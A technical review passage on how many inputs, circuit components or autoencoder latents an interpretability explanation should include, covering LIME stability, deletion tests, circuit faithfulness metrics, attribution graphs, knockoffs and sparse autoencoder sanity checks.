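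Visani and colleagues propose two indices for checking how stable LIME's explanations are across repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of inputs that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index is the share of pairs of runs in which the confidence intervals for an input's coefficient overlap, averaged over inputs. They tested the indices on a credit model with 20 inputs, running LIME ten times with seven inputs in each explanation. The indices distinguished a good choice of kernel width and ridge penalty from a bad one.

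The first index would be a poor way to choose $K$, because longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of seven from 20 inputs share 35% of their entries on average, and two lists of all 20 are identical.

In *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020), the stability indices help to set the kernel width. A wider kernel makes the explanation more stable but less faithful to the model near the input. The researcher sets a minimum fit for the linear model, such as an $R^2$ of 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. The explanations for two people in a US health survey needed different widths, and the one with the narrower kernel was less stable. A single setting may not suit every prediction. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to choose the width and the sample size.

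### Short lists for language models

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to find which sentences in a prompt led a language model to make a statement. The method deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original statement, and fits a lasso. One example used 32 altered prompts for a text of 98 sentences, and two sentences appeared to explain most of the response.

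They justify the lasso by counting "relevant" sentences, which were usually few. But a sentence counts as relevant only if removing it alone changes the probability by a factor of at least 2. Suppose removing any one of 98 sentences lowers the probability by a factor of 1.05, and these effects multiply. None of the sentences would count as relevant, yet removing half of them would lower the probability by a factor of about 11. The count also leaves out both sentences when two state the same fact, because removing either one leaves the other.

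The sparse model predicted the effect of new deletions better than ordinary least squares when there were few altered prompts. This supports the lasso as an estimator, but with 32 prompts it can select at most 32 sentences, even if more matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to individual tokens with the penalty fixed at 0.01, again on the grounds that models often rely on few sources.

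$K$ is hard to interpret without knowing what unit it counts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists tokens, phrases, sentences and whole documents as possible units for language models. Five documents could contain most of a prompt, while five tokens might not make up a phrase. Inputs can also matter only in combination. In one example from *SPEX* (2025), the method identified three of 128 sentences that acted together, an interaction that a list of separate scores would not show.

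Some researchers let $K$ vary with the input. One rule sets it at 10% of the text's length. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) instead sets $K$ to the number of tokens whose scores stand out from the others in the same text. It also reports that agreement between methods depends on $K$. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) explains that a $K$ that is too low omits important tokens, while one that is too high inflates agreement. Counting the tokens that stand out adapts $K$ to each text, but in the 200-word example it would probably pick the same five words and miss the other 80%.

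### Deletion and insertion curves

Another way to judge a list is to remove or add the inputs on it and measure how the model's output changes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes two such tests by Petsiuk and colleagues. A deletion curve shows the output as one removes inputs in order of importance, and a good ranking makes it fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds the most important parts first, so a good ranking makes it rise quickly.

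Setting $K$ where the deletion curve bends can leave out most of the score. In the 200-word example, the curve falls from 4.9 to 3.9 over the first five words and then falls a tenth as fast, so setting $K$ to five would leave 80% of the score unaccounted for. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, removing those five words lowers the probability only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

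Checking whether the prediction stays the same is an even less demanding test. *Noiser* (2025) describes removing the least important tokens one at a time until a separate judge model no longer gives the original answer. If the classifier predicts "positive" whenever its score is above zero, a single word contributing 0.2 would keep that answer, even though it accounts for 4% of the score.

The main objection to these tests is that the altered inputs look unlike the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing part was important. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores for images depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Replacements that removed information well also made the image unnatural sooner, and filling the gaps with a generative model did not solve the problem.

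*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two earlier remedies. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs, so it tests a different model. ROAD was developed after its authors found that the shape of a deleted region can reveal what the image showed, and it fills in the region instead of retraining. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), these tests rank attribution methods differently, and a deliberately wrong attribution can beat leading methods.

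The same problem affects text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the top 20% of tokens with random sets of the same size. For one model on a reasoning task, the chosen tokens beat 86% of random sets when the researchers deleted all other tokens, but only 43% when they replaced them with words from other examples. In 18 of 56 deletion tests, the chosen tokens did worse than random ones on average. The comparison can show that a list is no better than chance, but not that 20% is the right length.

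Longer lists can also score higher because they keep more of the text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. On film reviews, random attribution scores kept about 80 words and got a better result (0.132) than integrated gradients, which kept about 18 (0.089).

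Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same share of words. Most methods then beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan do not know whether the model needs that much context or the methods rank the top words badly. Either way, these results give little support for listing only the top 10% of words.

### What readers can absorb

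Reader studies provide limited evidence, and they address a different question from deletion tests. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues, in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of explanations made of visual concepts. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts, and participants were most accurate with eight or fewer.

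Naming more inputs does not necessarily make a model harder to understand. In *CoAX* (2026), a simulated user understood a model less well as the number of inputs grew, but better when each input came with its attribution. Real people may not behave this way. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether explanations improve understanding. Huang and Chan consider it unsettled whether people understand dense or sparse heatmaps better.

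A reader's sense of what looks right can't replace a test of the model. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between how closely the chosen tokens matched human explanations and how well they did against random sets of tokens.

### Reporting what the list leaves out

A limit of about eight items may suit a reader, but the model may have used 200. A practical solution is to choose the length for the reader and report the share of the effect that the list omits:

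$$\text{share left out} = \frac{\sum_{j \notin \text{list}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The absolute values matter because positive and negative contributions cancel. Contributions of +6 and −5 add up to 1, so a list with just the first would seem to explain 600% of the result. In the 200-word example, the share left out is 80%.

Noise can inflate this share. If the other 195 words had no effect but sampling error gave each a score of about ±0.02, the formula would still give a share of roughly 76%. Adding the omitted scores with their signs helps distinguish noise from real small effects. Independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving a total within about 0.3 of zero in most runs, compared with 3.9 if the small effects are real. Yang and colleagues found much of the missing signal for height in a similar way.

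Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing LIME's users how well the linear model fits the samples. This is useful, but a good fit can make a short list look too complete. Suppose a text has 200 words, and the five with the largest effects contribute 20% of the total score. If the samples keep or drop each word independently with equal probability, those five can still explain 72% of the variation in the score. The other words' small effects largely average out when about half the words are missing, but they add up when every word is present.

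When a list leaves out a large share of the score, making it slightly longer won't help much. In the example, covering 80% of the score would take 151 words. It would be more informative to name the five words, say that the other 195 together contribute 80%, and add up the scores within each sentence to show where that 80% comes from.

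## How many components should a circuit contain?

A list of influential words doesn't show what the model does with them. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, which traces a behaviour through the model's internal components. They usually test whether the circuit can reproduce the behaviour on its own, but circuits of very different sizes can pass this test.

### How researchers find a circuit

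The search begins with a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, recommends a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one would lead to a mixture of circuits. The most studied example is indirect object identification. A language model should complete "Anna and Paul had lunch, and Paul gave a book to" with "Anna". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Paul".

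The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so almost any component can influence any later one.

As in ACDC, researchers can score a connection by replacing its signal with one saved from an altered prompt, perhaps with different names, and measuring the change in the logit difference. This procedure, called patching, needs a separate run for every connection, so large studies often use an approximation called edge attribution patching:

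$$\text{score} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the original signal, $a'$ is the saved one and $m$ is the logit difference. A computer can find the slopes for all connections at once, but the approximate scores they give can be wrong. Suppose $m$ equals $a$ up to a maximum of 1, and patching lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The logit difference falls by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the approximate score is zero. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope between 3 and 0. The slope is 1 over the last third of that path and zero before it, so the average is 1/3 and the score is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

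Researchers then keep the connections with the largest scores and replace the signals on all the others. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference with every component replaced. A circuit that matches the full model's logit difference has a faithfulness of 1, or 100%.

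A circuit can match the logit difference and still fail to reproduce much of the model's output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which part of a model best approximates its full output, for parts of different sizes. A small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, but not the whole distribution.

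### A faithful circuit can leave out a backup

Researchers also want a circuit to be minimal and complete. A circuit is minimal if all of its parts are necessary, and complete if it contains every component the model uses for the behaviour.

Suppose either of two attention heads, A and B, can supply the name "Anna". The logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A circuit with only head A is perfectly faithful and minimal but incomplete. Disabling A reduces the logit difference to 0 in the circuit but leaves it at 3 in the full model, where B still supplies the name. Someone who relied on the circuit would wrongly expect disabling A to have the same effect in the full model.

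According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), researchers have tested completeness by disabling random components of the circuit and checking whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike. This could reveal the missing backup. But once the circuit includes B, neither head is necessary on its own, so a strict minimality test would reject the complete circuit.

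Backups also interfere with the search. If heads A and B back each other up, patching either one alone has no effect, so both score zero and a threshold removes both. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so it would drop one head and then keep the other, whose removal now matters. Which head it keeps would depend on the order of the search.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-known language-model circuit has this kind of redundancy. Kevin Wang and colleagues published it in 2022 after tracing by hand how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. Their circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. The circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference.

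That score depends on how Wang and colleagues replaced the rest of the model. They fixed every head outside the circuit at its average output on similar prompts with three different names. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and in one version the median was well over 100%. Using signals from a single altered prompt instead of an average tended to lower the score, as did replacing the signals at every token position.

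Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 138%. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit's score varied widely between prompts, so it fails on many of them despite its good average.

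The replacement method also affects which components belong in the circuit. If researchers set every signal outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to include the components that determine that the next word should be a name. If they use averages over similar prompts instead, those averages already contain that information, so the circuit can be smaller. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify the replacement method, as well as the task and the prompts, to define a best circuit.

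Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give a similar example from Python code. Their model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string, and the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Patching from one prompt to the other preserves the name, so a circuit can pass the test without the components that copy it. Replacing signals with their averages over general code removes the name, so the circuit then needs those components to pass.

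### Scoring circuits at every size

*MIB* avoids choosing one size by testing each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to 100%. If $k$ is the share of connections in circuit $C_k$, its two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits perform the task well, while a low CMD (circuit-model distance) means they behave like the full model. These goals can conflict. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, for a total of 3. A circuit with only the helpful head has a faithfulness of 133%, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

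CMD can also penalise a method for finding the harmful head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a component with a strong negative effect has a large absolute score, so it enters the circuit early and lowers faithfulness.

Mueller and colleagues found that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Exact patching sometimes did much worse. For one model on the indirect-object task, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They suggest this is because they used fewer prompts for exact patching, which is slower, or because scoring connections one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together.

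The benchmark compares methods and does not recommend a circuit size. Its scores give little weight to the small circuits that people can read, because circuits with up to 2% of the connections cover only a fiftieth of the range of $k$. A method whose circuits failed completely with up to 2% of the connections and worked perfectly with 5% or more would still have an excellent CMD of about 0.03.

Small circuits can fail badly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses edge attribution patching to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections for several versions of the indirect-object task. Their faithfulness on the kind of sentence each was found on ranged from −0.85 to 0.40. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored higher on plain two-person sentences (0.33) than the circuit found on those plain sentences (0.07).

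### Pruning an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built circuits for single prompts. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to approximate the outputs of a model's MLP blocks with a few active latents. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph whose nodes include the active latents, the prompt's tokens and the model's likely outputs. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

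Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph. They first take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, up to a chosen threshold. Their completeness score then measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from tokens and latents still in the graph. Both error nodes and pruned nodes count against it. This is not the completeness that a backup head violates, because it compares the graph only with itself. The table shows the results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

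| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |

Each extra node adds less than the ones before, but there is no clear place to stop. The default threshold is a compromise between detail and readability. Reporting the completeness score with the graph is good practice, because readers can then see that a tidy 55-node graph leaves out a substantial part of the computation.

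The score of 0.70 is calculated from the graph, not by running the model with all but the 55 nodes removed, so it does not mean that those nodes reproduce 70% of the model's behaviour. The graph also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, which leaves out part of the mechanism however many nodes are added. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the prompt, but not how the model recognised that option as correct.

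Errors can also hide the part of the mechanism that researchers most want to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, they could not trace the refusal back to its origin because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

### Heads, neurons and latents

A circuit's size is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons, on six tasks and mainly five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of components or neurons, which came to about 23 to 119 components, depending on the model, or about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples, a cutoff much like the one in stability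 selection.

When circuits were built from whole components, a task's circuit typically covered 89% of the circuit for a single example. But removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks mostly contained the same MLP blocks. When circuits were built from neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but the neurons that recurred across examples covered only 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

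It is hard to choose between whole components and neurons as the unit of a circuit. A circuit of whole components is short and repeatable, but it may mostly describe parts that the model uses for every task. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that many neurons inside supposedly important components are irrelevant to the task. A circuit of neurons is more specific, but one list of neurons may describe few of the examples.

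To compare circuits made of different units, *MIB* counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, and a neuron as the corresponding fraction of that component's connections. This puts the sizes on one scale but doesn't show which unit the model's mechanism uses. A mechanism can also be described without a circuit. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as machines moving between a limited number of states, and the size of such an explanation is its number of states.

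### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with the unit fixed, many circuits may explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer on every test input when run alone. Each of the 85 had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

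Some of the 85 circuits may be smaller ones with useless connections added, and preferring the smallest would rule out those circuits. But Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation. In the backup example, a circuit with only head A and a circuit with only head B are equally faithful and the same size.

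The number of explanations usually grew with the size of the network. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, but did not fall further beyond four tasks. Language models learn many tasks but are also far larger, so these experiments don't show how ambiguous their circuits are. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

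*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes methods that can prove a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. They search for sets of components whose joint removal breaks the behaviour. A faithful circuit must contain at least one component from every such set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest selection that does. The fastest method tested produced larger circuits, and the slowest came closest to the minimum. For heads A and B, the minimum is one head, so even a provably smallest circuit can be incomplete.

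### Circuits that change with the sample

In larger models, researchers can't list every circuit, but they can check whether a small change in the data or method leads to a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard drew 100 random samples with replacement from the same prompts and searched for a circuit in each. They used three standard tasks on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

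On average, two circuits for the same model and task had a Jaccard index of 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Part of this instability comes from the scores, which vary between prompts. On GPT-2, the exact score of a typical connection varied by about half its average. Scores from edge attribution patching often varied by more than their average.

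The search settings mattered even more. In one task, Llama had to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of the seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, but these circuits ranged from 10 to 28 connections. The smallest shared only three connections with the largest. Two researchers could therefore report very different mechanisms with nearly the same accuracy.

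The results for the indirect-object task are weaker evidence. The circuits there had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of them explained the behaviour well, we can infer little about good circuits from their instability.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index across resampled datasets is above 0.8. They recommend reporting this average with every circuit. That would be useful, but the average would be a poor way to choose a circuit's size, because larger circuits overlap more by chance, as longer LIME lists do.

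They also warn that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally good, because more data or better estimates might reduce it. Testing many pruning settings, as in *CIRCUS*, helps separate connections that survive at every setting from those that depend on the threshold. But the result still depends on which settings the researcher included.

### Training a model to have small circuits

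All these methods look for a small circuit in a model that was not trained to have one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead made the mechanism itself sparse by training small transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

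They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss of 0.15 while all other parts stayed at their average values. That loss corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. The target loss therefore determines the circuit's size, and a stricter target requires a larger circuit.

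Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, and another distinguished single from double marks. A later attention head used the first signal to find the mark and copied the second to the end of the string, where the model used it.

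Gao and colleagues checked that removing the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks. One circuit also led to a correct prediction about when the model would fail. The model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

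The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. Some of the extra computation comes from hardware designed for dense matrices and from a training method that leaves many neurons unused. Gao and colleagues hope to reduce it but don't expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also found that circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes.

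The comparison shows that two models can perform a task equally well with very different numbers of connections, so the task does not determine the size of its circuit. A large circuit in an ordinary model may therefore accurately describe distributed computation, and cutting it to nine connections could make it wrong. The comparison can't rule out that the pruning method finds small circuits less easily in ordinary models.

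Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This sharply raised the ordinary model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker. The sparse circuit therefore helped them find a direction that controls the ordinary model's behaviour, but the ordinary model may still use many more connections to produce that behaviour.

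## Can planted features and random controls calibrate the choice?

Nobody can look up the mechanism of an ordinary language model, but researchers can add something whose role they know, such as a variable with no effect or a feature they designed, and see which sparsity level handles it correctly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann did this by shuffling thousands of genes in the vitamin data, and other statisticians have turned the idea into a method with a guarantee.

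### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced that method in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2015). A knockoff is a fake twin of a candidate variable. It has no effect on the outcome, so a procedure that selects it has made a known mistake. The method has five steps:

1. Build a knockoff for each variable without looking at the outcome. The knockoffs must have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each must have the same correlation with every other original as its own twin does.
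2. Run the lasso on the originals and knockoffs together, starting from a high penalty and lowering it.
3. Give each pair a score $W_j$. Its size is the penalty at which the first of the two enters. Its sign is positive if the original entered first and negative if the knockoff did.
4. Choose the smallest cutoff $t$ at which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

5. Keep the originals whose scores are at least $t$.

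An irrelevant variable and its knockoff are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to enter first. The number of knockoffs that enter before their originals therefore estimates how many irrelevant variables enter before their knockoffs. Suppose the target $q$ is 10%. At one cutoff, 40 originals and 3 knockoffs qualify, and the estimate is (3 + 1)/40 = 10%. A lower cutoff admits 10 more originals and 4 more knockoffs, which raises the estimate to (7 + 1)/50 = 16%, so the researcher keeps the first 40 originals.

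The expected share of irrelevant variables in the final list, called the false discovery rate, is then at most $q$, however many true effects there are. This requires a linear model with independent Gaussian noise and at least as many observations as variables. The guarantee doesn't limit how many true variables the list misses. With a 10% target, the method returns either no variables or at least ten, because the estimated share of irrelevant variables is never below 1 divided by the number selected.

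Shuffling a variable removes its correlations with the other variables. In the earlier three-variable example, a shuffled copy of the irrelevant variable would not correlate with the two true ones, so it would enter the model late, and we would not see that an irrelevant variable can enter first. A knockoff would keep both correlations and be just as likely to enter first as the irrelevant variable itself.

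Like stability selection, knockoffs need a fixed list of variables, which an autoencoder in training doesn't have. Even with a frozen dictionary, one Gemma-2-2b activation supplies far fewer observations than there are latents. A later version, which Weinstein and colleagues studied, doesn't assume a linear model or limit the number of variables. But it needs the joint distribution of the variables, which nobody knows for latents.

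Knockoffs might still help with a narrower question, such as which latents in a frozen dictionary predict a text's topic, with each text as one observation. But a low error rate among the selected latents would not show that any of them matches a feature of the model.

### Planting the features

Researchers test the dictionary itself by planting features in synthetic data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placing 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. Their autoencoders had the correct dictionary size (3,200 latents) and the correct sparsity (an L0 of 20).

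When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find other solutions.

In a second version, the most common features fired on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on roughly one in 300,000. This is closer to real autoencoders, which have a long tail of rare latents. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%.

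Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so the recovery percentages would be higher if each feature were weighted by how often it fires. With this test's firing rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%.

The correct L0 was therefore not enough to recover the features. But this test had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, and by the lasso formula applied earlier to Gemma, $n/(2\log p)$, selection errors should begin at about 6. The threshold for Gemma was about 104, so an L0 of 200 would exceed it by a factor of about two, compared with about three here.

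Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench, the larger dataset with a true L0 of 34. The table shows how well the learned directions matched the true ones, as an average cosine:

| Design | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Every design did better at an L0 of 100, three times the true value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had considered 25 a good L0 on the same dataset. They also found Matryoshka best at matching directions, whereas here it was worst. The two teams used different training settings and different measures of the match.

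Which L0 looks best also depends on the measure. On this dataset, Chanin found that the match between directions stays high at high L0, but in most designs the latents' accuracy at detecting features peaks at a clear optimum and falls as L0 rises further.

### Random directions in a real model

Synthetic data can't show whether a benchmark score on a language model reflects correct latents. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some weights at or near their random starting values. A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its starting value. A frozen encoder fixes the weights that determine what each latent responds to. A "soft-frozen" decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

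These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

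Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as which country a city is in, without altering others. In a separate test, a language model described latents and predicted when they would fire. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. No single baseline does well on every metric. In their own significance tests, the trained autoencoders explained more variance in all 30 comparisons and did better in about two-thirds of the comparisons for one-latent probing and causal editing. But the gaps are small enough that a high score is weak evidence of correct latents.

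The soft-frozen baseline is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Some scores also stay high even when an autoencoder fails on other measures. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and classified text at chance, but it still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

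When choosing L0, a researcher should therefore look at the gap between the trained autoencoder and its control at each sparsity level. Klotz and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted an untrained autoencoder's score. In the Gemma tests, the soft-frozen autoencoder's editing score rose to 0.78 at an L0 of 320, higher than the fully trained version scored at any L0, so a rising editing score is not evidence of better latents. For one-latent probing, the gap was between 0.001 and 0.07 across L0 values from 80 to 320, too small to clearly favour one level.

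### Untrained language models

Another control trains the autoencoder as usual, but on a language model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the automatic interpretation scores and reconstruction were similar to those for trained models.

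A random network still gives different tokens different activations, so a latent can respond to a single word and be easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely checking results against random controls and measuring how abstract each latent's concept is.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared a trained GPT-2 with an untrained one. The share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed on the untrained model over a wide range of matching thresholds, while interpretation scores could stay high. Stability therefore depends on structure the model acquired in training, which a high interpretation score doesn't require. But the comparison used only one sparsity setting, so it doesn't show which $k$ best separates the two models.

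### Directions and firing

Chanin tested whether benchmarks detect a mismatch between latents' directions and their firing by shuffling the decoder directions of a public Gemma autoencoder. Each latent fired exactly as before but had another latent's direction. The probing and interpretation scores stayed the same, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

This affects the case for an L0 near 200 on Gemma, which is based on probing scores and the average cosine similarity between latents. A shuffled decoder would pass both tests, because shuffling changes neither measure.

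Bal examined directions and firing together in a July 2026 audit. The audit used a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Each feature is active on 5% of inputs, so an average of 1.6 are active at once. The TopK autoencoders had 128 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign:

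| $k$ | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

A researcher who minimised reconstruction error would have chosen the worst dictionary. But the table can't show which $k$ is best, because even the lowest value tested is above the average number of active features. At $k = 9$ and $k = 13$, the autoencoder may also use more latents than the activation has dimensions.

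Bal then presented each of the 22 features alone and checked whether its closest latent fired. At $k = 13$, the closest latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features. The abstract describes this as up to 77% of the features that pass the recovery bar, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing it. Few features passed at $k = 13$, so most of the 17 probably had no latent that matched them well.

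A rerun with stricter control of the computer's arithmetic gave very different numbers. At $k = 13$, 18 of the 22 features passed the bar, and 3 of those 18 had latents that never fired. At $k = 4$, all 22 passed, and 2 had latents that never fired. Bal considers the main finding unchanged, but the share of features recovered at $k = 13$ rose from 11% to 82% between runs, which casts doubt on the table.

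All five silent matches in the rerun have the same cause. The network represents two features as opposite ends of one direction, and the autoencoder learns one latent for that direction. The latent has a cosine of almost −1 with the second feature, but its activation can't be negative, so it never fires for that feature. Checking the sign of the cosine would have ruled out all five.

Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public GPT-2 autoencoder, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven passed, and one of those had a latent that never fired. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, a planted feature should count as recovered only if its latent also fires when the feature is present, which takes little computation to check.

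### Planted circuits

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. The circuit carries out a short program in 85 of them and performs the indirect-object task in the other. During training, researchers swap the same internal signals in the program and the transformer, and adjust the transformer until its output changes as the program's does. They also train the components outside the circuit so that changing them doesn't affect the output. A later expansion added 69 models.

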